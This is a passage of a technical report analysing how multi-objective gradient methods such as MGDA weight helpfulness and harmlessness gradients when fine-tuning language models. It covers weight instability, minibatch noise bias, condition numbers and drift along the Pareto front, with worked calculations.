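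With more than two objectives, the optimal weights are unique if the gradients are affinely independent, meaning the differences g2 − g1, g3 − g1 and so on are linearly independent. Three gradients satisfy this condition when their tips do not lie on one line. Different weights then always give different combined gradients, so only one set of weights can give the shortest. Conversely, if the gradients are affinely dependent and some optimal set of weights is all positive, weight can be shifted between the gradients without changing the combined gradient, so the optimum is not unique. This converse can fail when an optimal weight is zero. For example, the gradients (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2) lie on one line, but the optimum is unique because MGDA has to put all the weight on (1, 0).

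Suppose a developer adds conciseness as a third goal (own calculation). The helpfulness gradient is (1, 1), the harmlessness gradient is (−1, 1) and the conciseness gradient is (0, 1). Every weighted average has 1 as its second entry, so none can be shorter than (0, 1). All weights of the form (a, a, 1 − 2a) reach this minimum, including (½, ½, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If an error changes the conciseness gradient to (0, 1.001), the only solution is (½, ½, 0). If it changes the gradient to (0, 0.999), the only solution is (0, 0, 1). The sign of a 0.001 error therefore determines whether helpfulness and harmlessness get half the weight each or none, although the combined gradient changes by at most 0.001.

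Such cases matter for convergence proofs. Liu and Vicente's 2021 analysis of MGDA with minibatches assumed that the weights are Lipschitz. *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* rejects this assumption, arguing that the problem is not positive definite, so its solution is not unique. The assumption does fail in general, but this argument is too broad, because opposite gradients also make K singular and their weights are unique. For g and −g, the combined gradient is (2λ − 1)g, which has length zero only at λ = ½.

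### How the error in λ grows

Suppose that λ lies strictly between 0 and 1 and that the two gradients contain small errors e1 and e2. The combined gradient d has to stay perpendicular to g1 − g2, and this requirement determines how far λ moves. Ignoring products of errors, the change is

Δλ ≈ −[ (e1 − e2)·d + (g1 − g2)·(λe1 + (1 − λ)e2) ] / ‖g1 − g2‖².

If neither error is longer than ε, this gives

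|Δλ| ≤ ε/‖g1 − g2‖ + 2ε‖d‖/‖g1 − g2‖² (own calculation).

Errors can slide the line between the tips of the two gradients lengthwise or tilt it. Sliding accounts for the part of the bound with ‖g1 − g2‖ in the denominator, because a shift of length ε is a larger fraction of a shorter line. The part with ‖g1 − g2‖² in the denominator comes from tilting. When the line is short, moving its ends by ε turns it through a larger angle, so the nearest point moves further, and that distance is also a larger fraction of the line. An error shared by both gradients does not tilt the line, but developers usually compute the helpfulness and harmlessness gradients from separate preference pairs, so most of the sampling error is not shared.

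The tilting part disappears at a Pareto-stationary point, where d = 0. If the gradients there are opposite, ‖g1 − g2‖ equals ‖g1‖ + ‖g2‖, so the weights are most stable when the gradients are large and opposed. In the one-parameter sketch, g1 − g2 is −1 everywhere, and on the Pareto front an error of up to 0.1 in each gradient moves λ by no more than 0.1. The weights become unstable near a point that almost minimises both losses, because both gradients shrink there and the same sampling error is larger relative to them.

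The table shows how far λ moves from its correct value of ½ when two gradients of length 1 are mismeasured, with the helpfulness gradient 1% too short and the harmlessness gradient 1% too long. The last column multiplies the error in λ by ‖g1 − g2‖ to give its effect on the combined gradient. The condition number comes from the gradient matrix G and is explained below (own calculation).

| Angle | Condition number | ‖g1 − g2‖ | λ with the errors | Effect on combined gradient |
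|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180° | infinite | 2.00 | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| 179° | 115 | 2.00 | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| 120° | 1.7 | 1.73 | 0.507 | 0.012 |
| 90° | 1 | 1.41 | 0.510 | 0.014 |
| 60° | 1.7 | 1.00 | 0.520 | 0.020 |
| 10° | 11 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.087 |
| 1° | 115 | 0.017 | 1 | 0.009 |

At 10 degrees, the formula gives λ = 1.15, which MGDA clips to 1. At 1 degree, the error in λ is as large as it can be in that direction, but it changes the step by less than the original error of 0.01, because λ selects a point on the line between the two gradients and that line is now very short. The largest effect in the table occurs at 10 degrees, where the gradients are close enough for λ to be badly wrong but far enough apart for that error to change the step noticeably.

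Comparing logged weights from two runs can mislead a developer, because λ may differ by 0.5 even when the steps are nearly identical. To interpret the difference, the developer also needs to check ‖g1 − g2‖.

### How stable the combined gradient is

Chen and colleagues prove a lemma that covers all these cases, including those with clipped or non-unique weights. Let ε be the largest error in any single gradient, and let R be the length of the longest gradient, with or without errors. Write d for the combined gradient that MGDA computes from the exact gradients and d′ for the one it computes from the wrong ones. Both are unique, and

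‖d − d′‖² ≤ 4Rε, so ‖d − d′‖ ≤ 2√(Rε).

Uniqueness follows from the shape of the problem. All weighted averages of the gradients together form a convex set, and if two of its points were equally near the origin, the point halfway between them would be nearer still. The proof of the bound starts from the identity

‖d − d′‖² = ‖d‖² − ‖d′‖² + 2d′·(d′ − d).

1. An error of at most ε in each gradient moves every weighted average by at most ε. The shortest possible length therefore changes by at most ε, and the difference ‖d‖² − ‖d′‖² is at most 2Rε.
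2. Apply the old weights to the new gradients and call the result p, which lies within ε of d. Since d′ is the nearest point to the origin in the new set, d′·(d′ − p) cannot be positive. This leaves at most 2d′·(p − d), which is no larger than 2Rε.
3. The two bounds add up to 4Rε.

The argument compares the best values of the two problems rather than the old and new weights, an approach that the overview *Optimization Problems with perturbations* emphasises for perturbed problems in general. Chen and colleagues use the lemma to prove that minibatch MGDA converges for non-convex losses without assuming that the weights are Lipschitz, provided the batches grow during training.

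An example shows that no better exponent holds for all gradients (own calculation). Take g1 = (1, 0) and g2 = (1, 0.0995). The shortest combination is g1, so λ = 1. If an error of 0.01 changes g2 to (0.99, 0.0995), λ falls to almost exactly 0 and the combined gradient moves by 0.1, ten times the error. The lemma's upper bound is 0.2. With a correspondingly smaller gap between the gradients, an error of 0.0001 moves the combined gradient by 0.01, a hundred times the error.

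Even here, the wrong step lowers both true losses at 99.5% or more of the best joint rate. In general, if the gradient errors are at most ε, MGDA's step lowers both losses at a rate of at least ‖d‖ − 2ε (own calculation). This bound is negative when ‖d‖ is below 2ε, so the noisy method can stop lowering both losses together close to the Pareto front, where the final balance between helpfulness and harmlessness is also determined.

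For minibatches, Chen and colleagues use the lemma to bound the mean squared error of the direction by a constant divided by the square root of the batch size. The resulting worst-case bound on the typical error shrinks only with the fourth root of the batch size, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data per step. When ‖g1 − g2‖ is well above the sampling error, the error in the direction is roughly proportional to the sampling error, and a batch four times as large is enough to halve it.

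The lemma also assumes that the method applies the weights to the same gradients it computed them from. GAPO's last-layer shortcut breaks this assumption. Suppose the helpfulness and harmlessness gradients are both about 1 in the last layer, but 3 and −3 in the rest of the network (own calculation). The full gradients give λ = ½, and the two large entries cancel. The last-layer gradients are nearly equal, so they leave λ undetermined, and a tiny error can set it to 1. The model then follows the helpfulness gradient alone, which raises the harmlessness loss. The error in λ changes the step substantially because the method applies the weights to the full gradients, which are far apart.

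### What the condition number of the gradient matrix measures

*Independent Component Alignment for Multi-Task Learning* (Senushkin, Patakin and colleagues, 2023) proposes a different measure of stability for training one network on several tasks at once, the condition number of G. It equals σmax/σmin, where σmax and σmin are the largest and smallest singular values of G, which are the most and the least that G can stretch a list of coefficients of length 1. The ratio equals 1 only if the gradients are perpendicular and equally long. The paper calls the system ill-posed if the ratio is infinite, and excludes this case by assuming that the gradients are linearly independent.

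*Towards Stable Training of Parallel Continual Learning* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same measure, the condition number, to networks that take on new tasks during training. The paper describes it as a measure of sensitivity to changes in the input. In a two-task experiment with images, it fluctuated strongly under plain training. The paper's method keeps the condition number low but does not force it to 1, since that could erase useful differences in scale between the gradients.

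The condition number does not reliably show whether MGDA's weights are stable. For gradients g and −g it is infinite, yet the weights are exactly (½, ½), and the table shows that they barely respond to error. The condition number is 115 for two gradients either 1 degree or 179 degrees apart, but the weights are undetermined at 1 degree, while at 179 degrees the same errors move λ by only 0.005.

Reversing the sign of one gradient does not change the singular values of the gradient matrix, so the condition number can't distinguish gradients that agree from gradients that conflict. MGDA's weights depend heavily on that difference. The discrepancy gets worse as training approaches the Pareto front, where the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions and the condition number grows without limit, although the weights are well determined.

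An infinite condition number for g and −g does signal that the combined gradient is sensitive to sampling error. With equal weights, that gradient is zero, so any sampling error is infinitely large relative to it and determines the direction of the next step. More generally, when the weights are chosen in advance, the condition number limits how much a relative error in the gradients can grow in their weighted sum. It is therefore a suitable measure for Aligned-MTL, the method of Senushkin and colleagues, which starts from preset weights and never solves MGDA's problem.

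Aligned-MTL changes the gradients so that the matrix they form has a condition number of 1. At each step it computes the gradients' inner products, uses them to find the matrix's singular values, and sets all of these to the smallest. The resulting gradients are perpendicular and equally long, and the method adds them using the preset weights. Senushkin and colleagues prove that it converges to a Pareto-stationary point that fits those weights, which addresses the criticism that MGDA stops at an arbitrary one.

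The procedure is itself unstable when gradients are almost opposite (own calculation). Take two gradients of length 1 with preset weights of 0.8 and 0.2. At exactly 180 degrees, the smallest singular value is zero, so the algorithm uses the smallest nonzero one and produces a combined gradient of length 0.6. At 179 degrees, the smallest singular value is 0.012 and the combined gradient has length 0.010, so a one-degree change in the angle changes the step size by a factor of 60.

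The experiments behind the criterion don't settle the question for MGDA's weights either. Senushkin and colleagues tracked the condition number while networks learned three tasks on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and observed that models with a condition number of at most 10 tended to perform better overall. With equal fixed weights, performance on the tasks was 14.3% worse on average than with separately trained networks. With CAGrad, whose condition number was around 5, it was 1.5% worse. Aligned-MTL matched the separate networks.

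In that benchmark, however, the gradients were almost perpendicular, with cosines close to zero throughout, and one task's loss had a much larger scale than the others. When gradients are perpendicular, the condition number equals the length of the longest divided by the length of the shortest. The experiment therefore supports using the condition number to detect when one task dominates. But it included no nearly opposite or nearly equal gradients, the two cases that the condition number can't distinguish, and it measured accuracy on the tasks rather than whether a repeat would give the same weights.

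### The conditioning that matters

MGDA's weights always sum to 1, so any change in them sums to zero: weight that one goal gains, the others lose. Only such changes can make the solution ambiguous, and they affect the combined gradient through differences between gradients. Let μ be the least that G can stretch a list of coefficients that has length 1 and sums to zero. If errors change the matrix of inner products from K to K′, the optimal lists of weights λ and λ′ satisfy

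‖λ − λ′‖ ≤ ‖K − K′‖/μ²,

where ‖K − K′‖ is the largest factor by which K − K′ can stretch a list (own calculation). This is Daniel's result for MGDA, with positive definiteness required only where the constraints leave the weights room to move. It holds for clipped weights too. Chen and colleagues prove the same inequality for a version of MGDA with a penalty on uneven weights, with the strength of the penalty in place of μ².

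In the example with conciseness, μ is zero because the tips of the three gradients lie on one line. With two objectives, μ is ‖g1 − g2‖/√2. For gradients of given lengths, this is largest when they point in opposite directions, and it is zero when the gradients are equal. A ratio of singular values would not help here because two gradients have only one difference, so the ratio would always be 1. The important quantity is the size of that difference relative to the sampling error and the combined gradient. Developers can monitor the difference with almost no extra computation, since ‖g1 − g2‖² equals ‖g1‖² + ‖g2‖² − 2g1·g2, and MGDA already computes these three terms to find its weights.

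## Does sampling noise scatter the weights or bias them?

Sampling noise both scatters MGDA's weights at random from batch to batch and biases them by pushing λ the same way every time. Which effect dominates depends largely on how many directions the noise spreads across. In a model with billions of parameters, it may spread across thousands, and the weights can then be almost identical in every run but far from the values that the full data would give.

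### Why unbiased gradients give biased weights

A minibatch gradient is unbiased: its average over all possible batches equals the gradient on the full data. The weights computed from minibatch gradients are biased, because MGDA's formula contains squares, products and a division. For example, in a one-parameter model with a helpfulness gradient of −1 and a harmlessness gradient of 1, λ is 0.5. If the harmlessness gradient is always exact but the helpfulness gradient is −0.5 in half the batches and −1.5 in the other half, the average helpfulness gradient is still −1. However, λ is 0.67 in the batches with −0.5 and 0.40 in those with −1.5, so it averages 0.53 (own calculation).

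In *The stochastic multi-gradient algorithm for multi-objective optimization*, Liu and Vicente (2021) showed that minibatch MGDA has this bias and that an earlier analysis of the method had missed it. They measured it on two objectives with four parameters and 3,000 sample gradients each, drawing 10,000 batches at each batch size. The bias in the combined gradient shrank as the batches grew and vanished when a batch contained all the data.

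Some of that bias arises because the weights depend on the same errors that they multiply. When noise makes a gradient shorter in one batch, MGDA gives it more weight in that batch. Liu and Vicente found that this effect alone was larger than the total bias, so the shift in the weights must have partly offset it. The noise in their experiment was weak, with a single-sample noise energy of 0.8 against squared gradient lengths of about 2,330 and 810 (own calculation). The experiment confirms that the bias exists but gives little idea of its size in a language model.

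Bias can also arise after the weights are set. *Geometry-Aware Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) passes the combined gradient through another nonlinear rule, which limits the step size, and notes that noise from a single minibatch biases the resulting direction at any fixed batch size.

*Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* tests the effect of noise over whole training runs, using an example with two losses and two shared parameters. Each method starts from several points. With exact gradients, MGDA reaches the Pareto front from all of them. When the gradients contain random noise that averages zero, minibatch MGDA, CAGrad and PCGrad (which removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other) each end at dominated points from some starting points. The paper attributes this to a biased combined gradient that does not become zero where it should. Its own method, MoCo,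 computes the weights from running averages of the noisy gradients and reaches the front from every starting point.

Running averages reduce random error as well as bias, so the comparison does not show which of the two caused the failures. The example is also sensitive to ordinary training settings. Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023) tried the same two losses with different optimisers in *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*. With equal fixed weights and Adam, training reached the best average loss from every start within 709 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, but 100,000 steps were not enough at 0.001. The example shows that noisy methods can miss the front, but it is weak evidence about how often they miss it elsewhere.

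### How far the noise moves the weights

The size of the bias is easy to estimate when the two goals use independent batches and the noise fills many dimensions. An error in g1 adds its own squared length to the squared length of the gradient, so the measured ‖g1‖² averages the true value plus the noise energy N1. The errors in g1 and g2 are unrelated, so the measured inner product is right on average. Putting these averages into MGDA's formula gives

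λ ≈ (‖g2‖² + N2 − g1·g2) / (‖g1 − g2‖² + N1 + N2),

with the true gradients on the right (own calculation). Double sampling, which *MGDA Converges under Generalized Smoothness, Provably* (2024) uses, avoids the extra terms by multiplying gradients from two independent batches.

The formula is a weighted average of the exact λ and the ratio N2/(N1 + N2). The exact λ is weighted in proportion to ‖g1 − g2‖², and the ratio, which depends only on how noisy the goals' gradients are, is weighted in proportion to N1 + N2. When the noise is much larger than the difference between the gradients, the resulting weights depend almost entirely on the noise.

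The table uses the earlier pair of gradients, with lengths 1 and 2 at 120 degrees, so ‖g1‖² = 1, ‖g2‖² = 4 and g1·g2 = −1. For several batch sizes, it shows λ and the average rate at which a small step lowers each loss (own calculation). A negative rate means the loss rises.

| Batch size | N1 | N2 | λ | Fall in f1 | Fall in f2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 40 | 10 | 0.26 | −0.47 | 2.68 |
| 10× | 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.50 |
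| 100× | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| All data | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

At the smallest batch size, MGDA no longer improves both goals, even on average. It improves harmlessness but reduces helpfulness, only because the helpfulness gradient is noisier.

In this formula, adding noise to one goal's gradient always lowers that goal's weight. Noise in both gradients pulls λ towards N2/(N1 + N2), which is 0.2 here, so it would raise the helpfulness weight if the exact λ were 0.1. Equal noise energies pull λ towards one half, which could help explain weights that barely move in practice.

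The rule depends on the noise being mostly perpendicular to the gradients, as it is in models with many parameters. In the one-parameter example, the noise could only stretch or shrink the helpfulness gradient, and the noisier goal's weight rose from 0.50 to 0.53. Running Adam on each gradient before computing the weights can also favour the noisier goal.

GAPO's rescaling does not remove the problem, because it divides each gradient by a length that includes the noise. Here are the weights on helpfulness in the same example, with the coefficients on the original gradients scaled to sum to 1 (own calculation).

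| Rule | Exact gradients | N1 = 40, N2 = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed weights | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MGDA | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 0.62 | 0.49 |

With p = 2, the result is close to equal weights because noise makes the two gradients nearly perpendicular, and this version of GAPO matches fixed weighting when they are perpendicular. A developer might then run the extra gradient computations and get roughly the same result as with fixed weighting.

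Shifting weight away from a noisy gradient can also be deliberate. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GAC*, do this when they train a model on worked examples and by reinforcement learning at the same time. The developer specifies a target mixture of the two gradients, and the method looks for the weight that brings the noisy mixture as close as possible to it, in expected squared distance. If α is the target share of the worked examples, σs² and σr² are the noise energies of the two gradients, and Δ² is the squared distance between the true gradients, the best weight on the worked examples is

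(αΔ² + σr²) / (Δ² + σs² + σr²).

This is the noisy-MGDA formula with α in place of the exact λ. Minibatch MGDA therefore ends up, by accident, near the weight that minimises the expected squared error of a single step relative to the exact MGDA step. In the example, that error is 21.2 with the exact weight of 0.71 and 9.6 with the biased weight of 0.26 (own calculation).

The bias does make the step less erratic. In a maths test, models trained with Hu and colleagues' noise-aware weights scored 65.8%, compared with 62.1% for a fixed mixture, averaged over three seeds. But both of their training signals served the same goal, solving problems correctly, and rules checked the answers. When the goals are helpfulness and harmlessness, a lower squared error does not justify sacrificing one for the other. GAC also starts from a target that someone chose, whereas minibatch MGDA starts from the weights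 the gradients imply.

### Weights can be steady and still far from the exact value

How much λ varies around its biased average depends on the number of effective dimensions, which is roughly the number of perpendicular directions over which the noise is evenly spread. In many dimensions, the random variations in each direction's contribution to the squared length of the error mostly cancel, so the total is nearly the same in every batch. With Gaussian noise in n dimensions, the standard deviation of this squared length is √(2/n) of its average, which is about 1.4% for 10,000 dimensions and 45% for 10.

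For N1 = 40 and N2 = 10, this gives a standard deviation in λ of about 0.004 when the noise spans 10,000 effective dimensions and about 0.15 when it spans 10 (own calculation). The average λ is 0.26 in both cases. Nearly every batch gives a λ between 0.25 and 0.28 with 10,000 dimensions, while values between 0.1 and 0.4 are common with 10. Even with 10 dimensions, λ rarely comes near the exact value of 0.71.

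The figure of 0.004 is probably too low for real data, where some preference pairs have much longer gradients than others. Suppose the squared length of a single pair's error has a standard deviation as large as its average, and each batch contains 64 pairs per goal. The noise energy then varies by about 12% between batches, regardless of the number of dimensions, and λ varies by about 0.03 (own calculation), which is still small compared with a bias of 0.45.

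Weights are therefore reproducible but far from their full-data value when the noise energy is large compared with ‖g1 − g2‖² and is spread over many directions and many examples. At a given model, every seed then produces nearly the same wrong weight. A developer who trained ten times and logged λ would see close agreement and could easily mistake it for evidence that the gradients were accurate.

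Another reason scatter is a poor gauge of bias is that, where noise dominates, increasing the batch size shrinks the numerator and denominator together, so their ratio hardly becomes more stable. In the example with Gaussian noise in 10,000 dimensions, a batch 100 times larger reduces the bias by a factor of 13 but the scatter by a factor of only 2.4 (own calculation). Recomputing λ at one checkpoint with larger and larger batches can reveal bias that changing the seed at the original batch size would not. If λ moves steadily in one direction, as it does from 0.26 to 0.50 to 0.68 in the table above, the original weight was biased.

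Clipping also adds a smaller bias. If the exact λ is 1, an error can only lower the weight. With a scatter of 0.1 before clipping and no other bias, the average weight is 0.96 (own calculation). However, clipping should be rare in noisy, high-dimensional gradients, because it requires a clearly positive cosine between the measured gradients, and noise makes them nearly perpendicular.

### What changes when both goals share prompts

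Liu and Vicente assume that the objectives' random data are independent. Chen (2026), in *Improved Convergence Rates for Stochastic Multi-Gradient Descent which Close the Gap*, instead analyses a setting where a single minibatch supplies the gradients of all the objectives. Both settings have the same nonlinear source of bias, but in a shared batch the errors are usually correlated. Let C be the average inner product of the two errors. The formula becomes

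λ ≈ (‖g2‖² + N2 − g1·g2 − C) / (‖g1 − g2‖² + N1 + N2 − 2C).

With N1 = 40 and N2 = 10, C can range from −20 to 20, and the table shows how much its value matters (own calculation).

| C | Correlation between the errors | λ |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −0.5 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 0 |

Positive correlation makes the bias worse here. The helpfulness gradient repeats much of the error in the harmlessness gradient and adds more, so mixing it in does little to cancel noise. At a correlation of 0.75, MGDA gives the helpfulness gradient zero weight. If the noise energies are equal and both gradients contain exactly the same error, the extra terms cancel and the average λ equals its exact value, 0.71.

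Reinforcement learning commonly scores the same sampled responses for both goals. The two gradients for a given response then differ only in the advantage, so when noise dominates, their noise energies are roughly proportional to the variances of the advantages. If helpfulness scores spread twice as widely as harmlessness scores, the helpfulness gradient has about four times the noise energy, as in the 40 to 10 example (own calculation). The spread of a reward model's scores can therefore move the weights through the noise, even though nobody chose that spread to reflect how much each goal matters. Dividing each goal's advantages by their standard deviation would remove most of this difference.

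DPO behaves differently at the start of training if both goals label the same pairs of responses. While the model still matches its frozen copy, reversing a label only reverses the sign of that pair's gradient, so the two goals' gradients for each pair are either identical or opposite. The noise energies therefore start out nearly equal, and noise pulls λ towards one half, unless the labels agree on almost every pair (own calculation). The energies can diverge later if the model learns one set of labels faster than the other.

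Goals that share prompts can still have separate minibatches. Vári-Kakas and colleagues built one preference dataset per goal from a common pool of prompts, keeping a pair for a goal only if its two responses had different scores on that goal. Each goal then had its own minibatch at every step, and the smaller datasets repeated some pairs so that none ran out. If the datasets were shuffled separately, two goals' minibatches would seldom contain the same pairs, so treating the minibatches as independent would be a reasonable approximation.

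Correcting for the correlation is difficult in practice. Hu and colleagues derived a version of their weight with the same C terms, but the estimate of C was so unstable that including it tripled the number of large jumps in the weight. Accuracy rose by only 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and they left the terms out.

### How much of the measured conflict is noise?

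Noise distorts the angle between the gradients as well as their lengths. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, give an approximation for a single gradient. If the estimate is unbiased, its cosine with the true gradient averages about 1/√(1 + ν/B), where B is the batch size and ν is the noise energy of a single sample divided by the squared length of the true gradient. Comparing two independent noisy gradients applies this shrinkage twice:

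measured cosine ≈ true cosine / √((1 + N1/‖g1‖²)(1 + N2/‖g2‖²)).

In the example, the true cosine is −0.5 (120 degrees) but the measured cosine averages −0.04 (92 degrees, own calculation), so noise hides conflict on average. In individual batches, noise can also make goals appear to conflict when they don't, because the measured cosine varies by about 1/√n when the noise fills n dimensions. With 10 dimensions, the variation is 0.32, and two goals whose true gradients agree, at 60 degrees apart, would seem to conflict in about 45% of batches. With 10,000 dimensions, the variation is 0.01 and the sign would nearly always be right.

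Elich and colleagues compared conflict between tasks with conflict between samples. They trained image networks on several tasks, such as labelling the parts of a street scene and estimating depth. At intervals, they computed the cosine between the gradients of two tasks on one image, and between the gradients of two images for one task. They found no consistent evidence that tasks conflict more than samples do. On Cityscapes, the range of cosines between tasks lay within the range between samples. On CelebA, which contains face photographs with 40 attributes to recognise, the reverse was mostly true. But the lengths of the gradients differed more between tasks than between samples in every setting.

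Elich and colleagues call their comparison indirect, and vision tasks need not resemble helpfulness and harmlessness. But sampling noise comes from disagreement between samples, so their result is relevant to any method that treats a negative cosine as conflict between goals. Such a cosine is hard to interpret without knowing how well two batches for the same goal agree. In the example, the average cosine is 0.02 between two independent helpfulness batches and 0.29 between two harmlessness batches. Dividing the measured −0.04 by the square root of the product of those two averages recovers the true value of −0.5 (own calculation, using unrounded values). A developer can make this correction by splitting each batch in half and averaging the cosines over many steps.

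Evidence of tension between helpfulness and harmlessness goes beyond gradient angles. Tanwar and Atanasova found this tension in the outputs of trained reward models on test data, where noise in a single batch cannot explain it. The conflict can therefore be real even though one minibatch gives a poor estimate of its strength.

### How noisy are the gradients of language models?

Published measurements suggest that noise energies around 40 times the squared length of the gradient do occur. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the gradient noise scale, which is the batch size at which the noise energy equals the squared length of the true gradient, for more than 400 training runs. In language models with 22 million to 1 billion parameters, the noise scale reached about a million tokens. At that noise scale, the smallest batch used in the paper, 32,768 tokens, has a noise energy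 about 30 times the squared length of the gradient (own calculation).

Those models were learning to predict text from scratch, so the figure does not transfer directly to fine-tuning. Aach and colleagues found that changing the learning rate could alter the measured noise scale by nearly a factor of ten. At the same training loss, though, the noise scale was similar across model sizes, so there is no reason here to expect less noisy gradients from a larger model.

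In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths problems, sampling eight responses per problem, and measured the gradient's length at different batch sizes. If a gradient is mostly noise, its length should be proportional to the inverse square root of the batch size, an exponent of −0.5. The measured exponent was −0.47 between 64 and 1,024 problems per batch. The decline slowed only at the largest batches. Going from 2,048 to 4,096 problems multiplied the length by 0.82, whereas pure noise would have given 0.71.

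That last figure allows a rough estimate of the noise. If the true gradient had the same length in both runs, the noise energy was about 1.8 times that gradient's squared length at 2,048 problems and would be 58 times at 64. The same estimate predicts an exponent of −0.46 over the smaller batches, close to the measured one (own calculation). The estimate is approximate because the runs used different learning rates and so passed through different models, but it puts ordinary batch sizes well inside the range where noise can dominate MGDA's weights.

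For DPO, the evidence is less direct. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with the preferred and rejected responses swapped in a random half of the pairs. Swapping leaves almost no consistent preference to learn, yet the parameters moved the same distance, 1.37, in both cases. This is partly because Adam-style optimisers make the size of a step largely independent of the gradient's length. Noise alone can therefore produce a full-sized update, but the result does not give the ratio of noise to signal. On about 190 held-out pairs, two normal runs with different seeds chose the preferred response 65% and 74% of the time, against 51% for the run with swapped labels. With so few test pairs, chance in the test set could account for much of the gap between the seeds.

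None of these experiments measured helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the direction of the bias depends on which of the two is noisier. Response length might affect which one that is. Wei and colleagues prove that the noise of a basic reinforcement-learning gradient has an upper limit proportional to the number of actions, which are tokens in a language model. If a similar relation held for DPO, a helpfulness dataset of long answers could have noisier gradients than a harmlessness dataset of short refusals, and that alone would tend to make minibatch MGDA favour harmlessness.

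Developers who train on several processors can measure the two noise energies with little extra computation, because each processor already computes a gradient on its own share of the batch before the system averages them. With eight processors, let y be the average squared length of the eight separate gradients and x the squared length of their mean. The noise energy of the full batch is then about (y − x)/7, and subtracting it from x estimates the squared length of the true gradient. Aach and colleagues use the same method and smooth both estimates over many steps, because single readings are noisy. For the helpfulness gradient in the example, y would average 321 and x would average 41, which gives a noise energy of 40 and a true squared length of 1 (own calculation). Developers could do this separately for each goal to see how much of the measured λ comes from noise.

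## Do errors at each step average out, or do they shift the final balance?

A fine-tuning run takes hundreds or thousands of steps, so an error in the weights at one step affects the final balance only if later steps don't undo it. Under fixed weighting, later steps undo most of it, because each one pulls the model towards the same balance. MGDA has no fixed balance to return to, so a shift along the Pareto front stays, and a bias that recurs at every step adds up. With enough noise and enough steps, the final balance depends on which goal has the noisier gradient; otherwise, it depends mostly on the starting model.

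### Why errors fade under fixed weighting

Two simple losses show the difference. They extend the earlier one-parameter sketch to many dimensions, so that noise has room to spread:

f1 = ½‖x − a‖² and f2 = ½‖x + a‖².

Here x is the list of model parameters and a is a fixed vector of length 1. Helpfulness is best at x = a and harmlessness at x = −a. Every point between them is Pareto optimal. The model's position on this segment is x = s·a, where s ranges from −1 (all harmlessness) to 1 (all helpfulness). All results for these two losses are this report's own calculations.

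With a fixed weight w on helpfulness, the weighted gradient is zero only at s = 2w − 1. Each step reduces the distance to that point by a fraction α, the learning rate. At α = 0.01, less than 1% of any displacement from that point remains after 500 steps.

If the weight has a random error at each step, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.15, the errors largely average out. The final position has a standard deviation of only 0.02, which is as far as a constant error of 0.01 in w would shift it. For the same reason, training with weights drawn at random around a chosen average can end close to where fixed weighting at that average would. But if the weight is 0.1 too high at every step, the errors don't average out, and the model ends 0.2 too far towards helpfulness.

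Under MGDA, the exact weight at position s is λ = (1 + s)/2, which makes the combined gradient zero wherever the model is on the front. If the same independent errors disturb this weight, each one moves the model slightly along the front, and the exact weight at the new position does not move it back. The standard deviation of s is about 0.09 after 1,000 steps and 0.30 after 10,000, and it keeps growing until the model nears an end of the front.

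### How the starting point settles the balance under exact MGDA

As long as MGDA does not clip its weights, each small step lowers both losses by the same amount. The difference f1 − f2 therefore stays constant during training, and the model ends at a point on the front with the same difference it started with. In the example, f1 − f2 equals −2s, so the model keeps its initial s even if it starts away from the front.

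Ye and Liu (2021), in *Pareto Navigation Gradient Descent*, call it a "key disadvantage" of MGDA that the final model depends in a complicated way on the starting point and other settings. The rule about f1 − f2 holds only for small, plain gradient steps with unclipped weights. With large steps, clipping or the Adam optimiser, the rule fails and the end point is hard to predict even without noise.

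Because both DPO losses start at the same value, the rule implies that exact MGDA moves toward a model with equal losses. In the earlier case, randomly reversed labels keep the harmlessness loss above about 0.50. If the gradients conflict throughout, these labelling errors also limit what the model learns from the helpfulness data, because training stops with the helpfulness loss near 0.50 even if that data would have allowed much more progress (own calculation).

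Even when every run starts from the same model, exact MGDA preserves the balance that earlier training produced. In reinforcement learning, for example, exact MGDA on two rewards raises both equally, so a model that starts out more helpful than harmless ends with the same gap between the two.

Proofs that an MGDA variant converges usually cover only its distance to the Pareto-stationary set, not its position within the set. *FERERO* (2024) argues that this kind of guarantee alone leaves the theoretical benefit of MGDA variants over fixed weighting unclear.

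Fixed weighting does not always lead to the same end point either. Chen and colleagues, who proved the stability lemma for MGDA's combined gradient, found that fixed weighting got stuck from some starting points in a two-loss example also used in the MoCo paper. A fixed weight guarantees a single end point only if the weighted loss has a single minimum.

Their own method, MoDo, lies between the two. It carries its weights over from step to step and adjusts them at a rate γ. With γ = 0 the weights stay fixed, and with a large γ the method behaves like MGDA. In the example, with small steps and no penalty on the weights, a model that starts at s0 with weight λ0 ends with the weight

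λ = (αλ0 + γ(1 + s0)) / (α + 2γ).

A model that starts at s0 = 0.6 with equal weights ends at s = 0.10 if γ is a tenth of α, at 0.40 if the two are equal, and at 0.57 if γ is ten times α. The result depends on both the developer's initial weights and the starting model, and the ratio of the two step sizes, γ and α, determines how much each matters.

### How noise pushes the model along the front

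In minibatch MGDA, the same sampling errors enter the weights and the gradients. To first order, their effects along the front cancel in this example, because the combined gradient is perpendicular to the line between the two gradients' tips, and that line runs along the front. What remains depends on the squares of the errors, and its average is not zero. With noise energies N1 and N2 spread over many dimensions, and independent batches for the two goals, the drift works as follows:

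1. At position s, the gradients are (s − 1)a and (s + 1)a, so the exact weight is (1 + s)/2.
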